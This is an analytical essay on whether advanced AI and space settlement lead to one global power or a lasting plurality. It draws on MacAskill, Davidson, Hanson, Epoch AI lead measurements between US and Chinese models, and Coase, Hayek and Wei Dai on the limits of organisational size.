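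If a ruler sincerely wanted to give up power but left the army and its AI systems intact, somebody else could seize them and rule the world. The ruler could leave behind an authority to prevent this, but one strong enough to stop every would-be conqueror might itself be a singleton. MacAskill calls a similar problem the "lock-in paradox" in a book passage quoted on Overcoming Bias. He thinks people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects that a central power able to protect long reflection and limit competition might cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

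The ruler could instead destroy the central army and divide its AI systems among many independent states. This would leave no global authority for anyone to capture, but the states would stay independent only if each could defend itself against the others.

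## The case that a divided world could become permanent

If states divided up a world government's army, each would be safe only while the others could not conquer it. No state has ever been able to count on such safety for long, because new weapons, alliances and leaders keep changing who can defeat whom. A divided world could become permanent if conquest required more resources than any power could ever muster, or if the powers moved so far apart that they could no longer fight.

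### Holding and taking

Under defence dominance, holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, so even a weak power can keep what it has. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage for a time, until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that if defence still had the advantage once people had invented every major technology, no later invention could take it away. He thinks defence might have this lasting advantage in star systems, in which case their first owners could hold them indefinitely.

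The first division of the stars would then matter a great deal. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups strongest when settlement began would own nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Governments might agree on a more principled procedure, but any mistake in it could last just as long. Owners could still sell star systems or give them away, but MacAskill expects who ends up owning them to depend heavily on the first division.

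MacAskill does not try to show that star systems would be easy to defend. A defender would have the whole output of a star and could scatter its factories among planets and asteroids, while an attacker would have to bring or build everything it needed after a journey of several light years. Watchful defenders would also see a fleet leave the nearest star more than four years before it arrived if it travelled at half the speed of light, but only about 16 days before if it travelled at 99% of the speed of light. A one-kilogram projectile at the higher speed carries as much energy as 130 megatons of explosive, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Destroying a settlement may therefore be far easier than capturing it. Fear of retaliation might still keep the peace, as it has between nuclear powers, but that is a different kind of stability from the one MacAskill describes.

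Defence dominance would also preserve whatever distribution of power existed when it began. It could protect a thousand small states from a large one, or leave one power owning 99% of the galaxy. It would protect a singleton less, because a rebel province that seized its own star system could also defend it easily.

Having many powers would not be enough to keep the world divided. Suppose that each power has a 1% chance per century of losing its independence to another, and that no new powers form. On average, ten powers would shrink to one in about 19,000 years. A hundred billion powers, one for each star in the galaxy on a low estimate, would take only about 250,000 years if we ignore travel time, because conquests are much more frequent when there are more powers. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, objected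 that immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until some wiped out others, so natural selection would continue to shape the future. This objection holds unless defences almost never fail.

The balance between attack and defence can also change without any new invention. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models ground invasions and attacks on software. In both models, when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

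An example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a system has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker must find one that the defender missed. If each side has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 39% chance of getting in. If both sides search harder and that 5% rises to 50%, the attacker's chance rises to 94%. If it rises to 99%, the defender repairs nearly every flaw and the attacker's chance falls to 9%.

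AI could greatly increase the effort on both sides, which in this example eventually favours the defender. But the world might first go through a period in which attackers usually win, and one power could conquer the rest during that period.

Attackers may already have the advantage in Earth orbit. The Space Review describes documents, revealed by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, about a Russian and Chinese partnership against SpaceX's Starlink satellites. One Chinese presentation proposed cheap weapons that could each destroy many satellites, faster than SpaceX could launch replacements. But satellites are unusually exposed because they follow predictable paths and cannot hide, so their weakness is a poor guide to how well a whole star system could defend itself.

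### Distance and central control

Even a power that could conquer distant settlements might be unable to govern them. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A government on Earth could still tax Martians and pass laws for them, but it couldn't direct a battle there minute by minute. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an order crossing it would take about twenty times the length of recorded history.

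Suppose a settlement 1,000 light years from the capital rebels. The news takes 1,000 years to reach the capital, and a fleet takes at least another 1,000 to reach the settlement. If the rebels' industry doubles only once a century, it will have grown a millionfold by the time the fleet arrives. A central government could do little about such a rebellion after it began, so it would have to prevent it.

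A civilization could keep its distant colonies under the same rules by sending a garrison of loyal AI systems with every group of settlers. With error correction to preserve their goals, the garrisons could enforce those rules without asking for instructions. Bostrom's definition would still count the civilization as a singleton if its parts acted like one agent. So distance alone doesn't guarantee independence, but it would make some protections against faction useless. If two garrisons on opposite sides of the galaxy disagreed, each would act on its own view for tens of thousands of years before a central group of interpreters could settle the dispute. The founders would have to foresee such disputes or accept that their colonies might slowly come to follow different laws.

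The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so in the very distant future no signal will be able to travel between our small group of galaxies and the rest. Settlers who had reached other groups by then would be permanently out of reach, however good anyone's weapons were. They might all hold the same values if they had come from one source, but no single authority could respond to events across all the groups.

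### Settlers nobody can recall

*AGI and Lock-in* gives independent waves of space colonists as an example of lock-in. A late pursuer would have great difficulty catching them. Suppose one group leaves at 98% of the speed of light, and a fleet sets out after it ten years later at 99%. The fleet would need 980 years to catch up. A radio message sent when the fleet left, ordering the colonists home, would take 490 years to reach them, and they could ignore it.

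The colonists would not need strong defences at first, because most of their rivals could not reach them. They would need strong defences later, when neighbouring waves of colonists met and there was no unclaimed territory left between them. If defending territory took few resources by then, the borders might never move again. Otherwise, wars could continue, and one wave might eventually absorb the others in its part of the galaxy.

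A civilization that captured most of the Sun's light could send out such waves using little of that energy. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm would power the launch of small probes that could copy themselves on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg considered speeds of 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light. The slowest probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range, and the fastest could reach about 4 billion. Launching them all would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about six hours.

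The kinetic energy of a single probe makes these figures easier to believe. A one-kilogram probe travelling at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, and the Sun emits enough energy for 27 billion such probes every second. A real launcher would waste some of its power, and the probes would need a way to slow down. But even if these problems multiplied the energy needed per probe a thousandfold, the Sun would emit enough in a few hours to send one to every star in the galaxy. MacAskill imagines each probe carrying an AGI and microscopic robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

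Building the swarm would take longer than launching the probes. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, says Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs about 36 years. The essay's author notes in the comments that this figure leaves out refining the materials, but also that it allows five years to make each collector, which seems too slow for robots designed by advanced AI. The author's own subjective guess is 20 to 60 years.

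Robin Hanson asked in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) what sort of colonists would end up at the frontier. In his model, colonists arrive at an "oasis", a place with usable resources, build up their industry, and launch "seeds" towards the next one. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and how far to send them. The frontier comes to be occupied by descendants of the colonists whose choices moved it outwards fastest, whatever the original colonists wanted.

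Suppose that oases are 10 light years apart and that seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. Colonists who stay 10 years at each stop advance at a third of the speed of light, while those who stay 100 years advance at a twelfth. The faster colonists travel four times as far in the same period and, if they spread in every direction, claim 64 times as much space. Under enough pressure, colonists might burn whatever resources helped them stay ahead and leave depleted star systems behind. Each group might prefer a slower, less wasteful expansion, but any group that slowed down alone would lose its place at the frontier.

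Carl Shulman replied to this kind of argument in *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder Than Just Spreading* (2012), arguing that colonists can travel fast without valuing speed for its own sake. A civilization that wanted its descendants to be happy could launch seeds just as quickly as its rivals, because it would need territory to make them happy in. It could put off using its new resources for anything else until the race was over. If AI systems copied its goals faithfully, the seeds would still have the same goals when they arrived. In the example above, waiting 10 years around a star with 5 billion years left would use up one part in 500 million of the star's remaining life.

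Shulman's reply is weaker if the race consumes the resources themselves, since there might be little left to enjoy. But the speed of light limits how much faster colonists can travel by using more energy. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy and makes a probe only 0.9% faster. If Armstrong and Sandberg are roughly right about the energy required, colonists could travel almost as fast as physics allows while using a tiny part of each star's output. Hanson's selection effect would still eliminate groups that refused to expand or paused for too long. The survivors could have very different values, and if each could defend its territory, selection between them would largely stop once the empty space ran out.

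### The first to take the Sun's energy

Before anyone settled other stars, one power might use the solar system's resources to end the division on Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a swarm of solar collectors that caught a thousandth of it would collect about two million times as much as the Earth receives. A country that controlled most of that energy could outgrow every other country without attacking anyone.

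Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country with 60% of world output would not improve its relative position by claiming 60% of the solar system. To do that, it would have to claim a larger share, perhaps by arriving first, and other countries might intervene if they saw this coming. Forethought leaves open whether the race to claim the solar system would be winner-takes-all. But even a proportional claim could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of the world's output because it has better technology. Once it reaches the limits of technology, its rivals can catch up by copying it. If it has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, they will have the same technology but only a tenth of the resources.

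The EA Forum essay gives a reason to expect a large advantage for whoever builds solar collectors in space first. Collectors provide the power to mine asteroids and build more collectors, so growth compounds. The essay estimates that the first builder's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in four years, so a rival starting four years after a $500 million project would need about $40 billion to match it. The first builder might also pass off its work as ordinary asteroid mining, though the essay gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long. Several owners might also find it hard to share the sunlight, since anyone can shade a swarm of collectors by building another one closer to the Sun.

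Commenters doubted parts of this argument. One argued that any country able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, so every country with the technology would already be racing and none would let a rival get a year ahead. Another objected that autonomous factories in deep space are so far beyond present technology that developing them would take an enormous and very visible effort. A third, whose own argument resembled Forethought's, suspected that growth on Earth could give one country a decisive advantage before space mattered much.

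A country also has to reach space before it can claim anything there, and a few companies, above all SpaceX, provide most of the transport. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) reports that SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a Forethought podcast episode (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could then keep its rivals out of space.

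One possible method is to shoot down their rockets. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme, includes plans for satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines were still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) notes that the number of satellites required depends on the adversary. A satellite in low orbit is out of range of any given launch site most of the time. If only one in 50 were within range at any moment, stopping a single rocket would take about 50 satellites, and stopping 20 launched together would take about 1,000. Interceptors that worked well enough might also weaken nuclear deterrence, one of the main things keeping power on Earth divided. The Forethought episode covers whether dominance in space could break deterrence altogether, and Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain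 from using it.

Debris is a cruder method. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* raises the possibility that a country could leave Earth and then fill low orbits with fragments to stop others from following. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests that much better techniques may exist, and that militaries have probably already considered them for stopping missiles.

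Parrack and Davidson discussed how rivals might fight back against a blockade with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. American launch capacity may also grow more slowly than Forethought assumes. A reader of an earlier Forethought piece on data centres in orbit put the chance of daily Starship launches or a cost of $100 per kilogram by 2032 at less than 5%. Slower growth would give China and others time to build their own rockets, but would not by itself remove the American lead.

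### Whether unification comes before departure

Whether one power or many control the future may depend largely on whether somebody unites the Earth before independent settlers leave it. A world government that already controlled every launch site could forbid settlement, or allow only settlers accompanied by loyal garrisons. If independent groups had already reached other stars, uniting the Earth would only create a local government with rivals it could not reach. In the model of rival permanent states, such independent settlement is one way the world could become permanently divided.

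AI would probably bring both global unification and independent space settlement closer. The intelligence explosion that gave one country a decisive advantage could also produce the probes needed for settlement. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one power will take control of the Earth. If independent settlement becomes possible after 20 years, the chance that a singleton will have formed by then is 33%. If it takes 100 years, the chance is 87%. Anything that delays settlement without delaying unification therefore makes a singleton more likely.

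This is a problem for some of MacAskill's proposals. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests restricting claims on space resources, for instance by requiring multilateral approval. The restrictions might apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They could stop one country from using the Sun's energy to dominate the rest, but they would also keep everyone on Earth for longer, within reach of any power that gained a decisive advantage there. The delay would do more to preserve a plural world if governments used it to agree on how to divide the stars.

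A ban on departures would also be hard to enforce indefinitely. Ignoring launcher losses, accelerating a one-kilogram probe to half the speed of light takes about as much energy as the world's power stations now generate in an hour. Once the technology existed, a group with a large power supply and a hidden launcher might be able to send one without a Dyson swarm. A world government could respond by sending faster probes to claim most of the stars first, so a single escape would not end a singleton immediately. But if the escaped probe reached an empty star system and built defences before anyone else arrived, the government might never be able to remove this rival.

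## How large the leader's advantage would be and how long it would last

A power that wanted to unite the Earth before independent settlers left would need a large lead in AI and have to keep it long enough to use it. People usually measure such leads in months, but a four-month lead could be a slight or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how fast AI is improving.

### From months to multiples

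Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and a follower always has the capability the leader had *L* months earlier. The leader is then *L*/*d* doublings ahead, or 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable.

| Follower's lag | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 13 months | 2.1 | 9.5 | 8,192 |

As growth accelerates, a follower that stays exactly four months behind can fall from near parity to a sixteenth of the leader's capability. To keep the ratio steady, the follower would have to halve its lag every time the doubling time halved.

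These ratios apply to things that can double, such as the amount of research an AI workforce does in a day, and not to military power. A country with sixteen times as much AI labour might design missiles sixteen times as fast, but it would still need factories to build them. If military output is proportional to the square root of the product of AI labour and factories, sixteen times the AI labour gives only four times the output. If the rival has four times as many factories, the advantage shrinks to a factor of two. Even a large advantage in output might not overcome a nuclear deterrent. In hacking, however, a small advantage could have a large effect, because a slight improvement might take an attacker from failing to break into a network to controlling everything on it.

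### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies to assess whether one country could outgrow the rest. He assumes that AI and robots can do mental and physical work. A country can then use its output to build more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up. Davidson calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. He also leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

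He begins with countries that neither trade nor copy one another. If a country starts with output *Y*₀, its output after time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is the same for every country. Turning both sides upside down gives 1/*Y*(*t*) = 1/*Y*₀ − *kt*, which shows why a lead widens. The reciprocal of every country's output falls by the same amount each year, and this matters far more to a country whose reciprocal is already close to zero.

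Suppose country A starts with 60% of world output and country B with 40%. When A has doubled its output, its share is only 67%. Its share is 86% when its output has grown tenfold and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold, even though B's output has nearly tripled by then. If A's first doubling takes five years, it needs just under five more to reach a hundred times its starting output, so most of its gain in share comes in the second half of that period.

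B follows the same path as A after a fixed delay *L*, so a constant lag again produces a growing ratio. If *r* is the time left before the formula would make A's output infinite, A's output is 1 + *L*/*r* times B's. With a four-month lag, A's output is about 1.2 times B's two years before that date, twice B's four months before, and nine times B's two weeks before. The final ratio depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to produce the vast majority of it. He finds it plausible that the most advanced economies could eventually double in weeks.

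If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if everyone got the new technology at once, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a third of it to eight thirds, the American share would be 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

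But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers around the world, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade. If the break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share and could recover quickly at the growth rates he imagines. It could also gradually separate from other countries, or use the threat of a break to demand trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

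He is much less sure about copying. Other countries can learn from a product by taking it apart, and can train their own AI on the answers of any model they can use. He points out that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when given more computing power at the time of use.

The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company could earn more by having its AI direct workers in, for example, a German factory. Germany might then build the first advanced robots and use them to build more there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which might drive customers to Chinese AI. Davidson expects a great deal of copying unless the government makes a large, well-coordinated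 effort to stop it.

The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 might later outgrow the remaining 25, much as Bostrom's conspirators might exclude one another. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

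He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it worked hard to stop others from copying it, but he doesn't know whether it would. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports so that they outgrow authoritarian countries. That would concentrate power without creating a singleton, unless the allies also came under one authority. A small group that seized the American government might make the same effort for its own benefit.

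In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could do it. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that bought $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month would own $512 trillion after nine months. If its stock doubled only once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would own about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He later added that a burst of software progress might come first and make monthly doubling more plausible, but he still thinks a company is less likely than a country to succeed.

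### How far behind the followers are

The measured gaps are between AI models, not whole economies. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single index of model capability. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares closed models, which people can use only through their developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in its study of 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open one. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out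 ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months' progress.

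A gap that looks trivial as a percentage can take months to close. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. In April 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158. That gap is only 4%, but it would take nearly six months to close at the recent rate of progress.

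The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released from January to September 2025.

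AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no human defenders. In a separate test, CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown since AISI's tests, because Epoch used different ones.

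Leadership changes much more often among companies than among countries. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A model can also lose the lead to a newer one from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o3-pro passed o3. Still, no American company has recently held a lead long enough to suggest that it could dominate the others. None of these changes put a Chinese model on top, however, so the figures give less reason to doubt that the United States as a whole could dominate.

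### What keeps the followers close

Comparisons of public models may understate the leader's advantage, because companies can keep their best systems private. American laboratories often use their strongest models internally for months before release, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead. Epoch AI also notes that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones.

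The largest gap is in computing power, where the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind, but that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

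If, as these estimates suggest, 16 times the computing power (four doublings) is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth a little over three months. A lag of 6.5 months is therefore roughly equivalent to having a quarter of the leader's computing power. That is a serious handicap, but much smaller than the gaps of a hundredfold or more that appear when capability doubles every month.

China also relies on American hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some chips legally or through smugglers, but they get most of their access by renting chips in other countries. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data online could have taken months. They planned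 to train their model there and fly home with it.

Distillation can be very effective for a small model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. Its effect on the best models is harder to measure. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the known distillation campaigns had very mixed effects, and notes that it is hard to tell what else Chinese laboratories did with American models. China also has many of the world's best AI researchers, so it would still make progress without American help.

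The United States has begun to restrict both kinds of help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that tighter controls on renting chips and on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on another widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though some of the difference comes from a recent change in how that index is calculated.

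Only four months earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion after the release of an earlier Kimi model. It said that newer American models might regain some of the lead, but that China had shown it could close the gap quickly. Both reports came soon after notable releases, so neither is a good guide to the average gap.

The restrictions are an early test of Davidson's main uncertainty because a leading country is using them to try to prevent copying. Suppose they worked perfectly and the lag grew from seven months to 13. If capabilities doubled every year, the leader would go from 1.5 times as capable as its follower to 2.1 times. If they doubled every month, it would go from 128 times as capable to more than 8,000 times. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028,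 but the company would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

A country whose rivals depend on it might be able to slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk imagines that copying gives China six months of progress and that American laboratories hold back new models for another six months. Chinese laboratories would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might change little. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. Only its own resources would let it keep advancing if American progress stopped.

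### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A lead could become decisive much sooner if the leader's AI did most of the work of improving its successors. Laboratories report that their systems do a growing share of this work. A study in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Yet Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

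These reports are compatible. Suppose AI makes half of all research work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. A project that took 100 days now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so research speeds up only 1.8 times. If AI does the same for 90% of the work, the project takes 19 days and research goes more than five times as fast. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research with little visible speedup, then accelerate sharply as it automated the last few steps.

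Some steps in research may be hard to speed up however many AI researchers a laboratory has. For example, an experiment that depends on the result of an earlier one can't start until the earlier one finishes. The economist Phil Trammell argues on Epoch's site that millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they could divide up their work and recombine the results.

Test scores don't show a recent speed-up either. Progress on Epoch AI's index accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, but Epoch links this to the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Since September 2024, the best scores have risen at a steady rate. If AI were already multiplying the speed of research, they should have begun to rise faster, unless other sources of progress slowed at the same time.

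This evidence may be going out of date. In November 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, assessed the acceleration in Anthropic's research. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer counted that assessment among recent updates suggesting that powerful AI might arrive sooner than people had thought.

The usual measure of a lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, would also be slow to show that the leader was pulling away. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader doubles its speed, and the follower keeps its old pace. Six months later, the follower has reached the level the leader had a month before it sped up, so its measured lag is still seven months. But in those six months the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the follower now needs 13 months to reach the leader's current level.

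### Measurements that would favour one power or several

Evaluators could detect such a change by reporting how long a follower would need to reach the leader's current level, as well as how long ago the leader passed the follower's level. Doing this well would require access to unreleased models. If one laboratory kept up a twofold acceleration for a year while its rivals did not, that would be strong evidence for a single dominant power. If several laboratories accelerated together, the outcome would depend on whether their lags shrank as quickly as their doubling times, because a follower less than one doubling time behind has more than half the leader's capability, however fast both are moving.

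If the new American restrictions hold and Chinese models fall to about 13 months behind, that will show that China's position depended largely on access the United States could withdraw. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind for several years with little access to American chips or models, it will be much harder for anyone to stop the technology spreading. A rise in China's share of the world's computing power would also make an outcome with several powers more likely, even if the lag between models didn't change.

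In Davidson's model, the most important economic figure is the leading country's share of world output, or the share of a bloc prepared to act together. A share that was above half and still rising would favour one power, particularly if the leader also stopped selling its best technology abroad. For a single company, how fast robots and factories can reproduce themselves matters more. If their number doubles once a year, a company with a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI cannot come close to owning half the world's physical capital.

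## Whether AI removes the limits on the size of one organization

A country or company that outgrew the rest of the world would still have to run what it had gained. Organizations become harder to run as they grow, because reports reach the top late or distorted and subordinates have their own aims. If AI removed these difficulties, one organization might keep absorbing others until it ran the whole economy. Otherwise, even a power without rivals would have to leave most decisions to others.

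### Why organizations stop growing

Inside a company, a worker moves to another department because a manager says so, whereas in a market, people move because someone offers them more money. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why economies use both methods. He answered that using markets has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. A long contract avoids some of this work, but nobody can foresee exactly what they will need. An employment contract solves this problem because the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, so the employer can settle the details later.

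Coase then had to explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He suggested that as a firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to manage and its managers use resources less well, and that some people want higher pay to work in a large firm because they would rather run a small one. A firm therefore expands until managing one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

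Suppose that buying any service on the market costs $10 in searching and negotiating. Managing services internally costs one cent for the first, two cents for the second, and so on. The firm stops growing at 1,000 services, where the two costs are equal. If AI halves the cost of management, the firm grows to 2,000. But if AI also halves the cost of using the market, the firm stays at 1,000. Coase noted that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced market costs more than internal ones. The same is true of AI, which can find suppliers and draft contracts as well as manage staff. To remove the limit, AI would have to stop the cost of managing each additional service from rising as the firm grows.

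Friedrich Hayek described another limit in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he argued against economists who thought a central authority could plan a whole economy. A committee of experts might master the relevant science, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics leave out such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

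Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make economic decisions. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, but can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economize, though hardly any know why. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only when something changes. A singleton that halted technological and social change to protect itself would therefore need much less local knowledge than one that kept growing.

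Even a centre that could process every report it received would need people to report honestly. A factory manager may hide spare capacity to get an easier production target. Her superiors can send auditors, but auditors cost money and may have reasons to please her. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the agent, who carries out an order, wants something different from the principal, who gives it.

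### Copies loyal to one person

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that loyal AI would remove most of these conflicts of interest. Many industries already favour large producers, which can spread fixed costs over more sales. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose one company has a monopoly on engines and another on boats, neither has production costs, and the number of boats sold is 100 minus the price in thousands of dollars. If the engine maker sets its price first and each company maximizes its own profit, an engine costs $50,000, a boat costs $75,000, and 25 boats sell. A merged company would charge $50,000 for the whole boat, sell 50, and earn a third more than the two companies combined.

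According to Dai, companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things, which leads them to hide information and forces managers to monitor them. If every worker were a copy of one AI with the chief executive's goals, the copies could get the truth by asking one another. Considering output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything.

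He expected some governments to notice this. They might nationalize all productive resources and put them under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader. Countries that didn't do the same would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling if AI reaches human level and people can align it to a particular person. But he thought that separate copies would still know different things, and that sharing this knowledge might take a lot of resources. When Shah worked at large companies, his problem was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, not that he disagreed with it. He thought a loyal copy might have the same problem. He also thought that specialized AI services, each trained for one task, might still have conflicting aims.

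Dai replied that the owner could run each division like a separate company and step in only when coordination offered an unusual gain. Each division could keep its own accounts, so its losses would still be visible. Hayek had argued that even a single mind that knew everything would have to attach something like prices to its resources, or else work out the whole economy again after every small change. An economy with one owner might therefore look much like a market from the inside.

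Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were a bigger problem than the others. Dai still had some doubts, because Hanson had told him that people with identical values can coordinate badly. Copies that learn different things may even form factions.

They disagreed more about politics. Shah expected competition law to stop any company from absorbing the economy, and worried more about a government that its people no longer controlled. He also asked why an inefficient country would disappear if nobody attacked it. Dai answered that it would survive with a shrinking share of the world's resources and little say in the future. Davidson's growth model shows how that could happen, but only if centralization makes a country grow faster. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and took this as a warning about predictions from theory,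 including his own.

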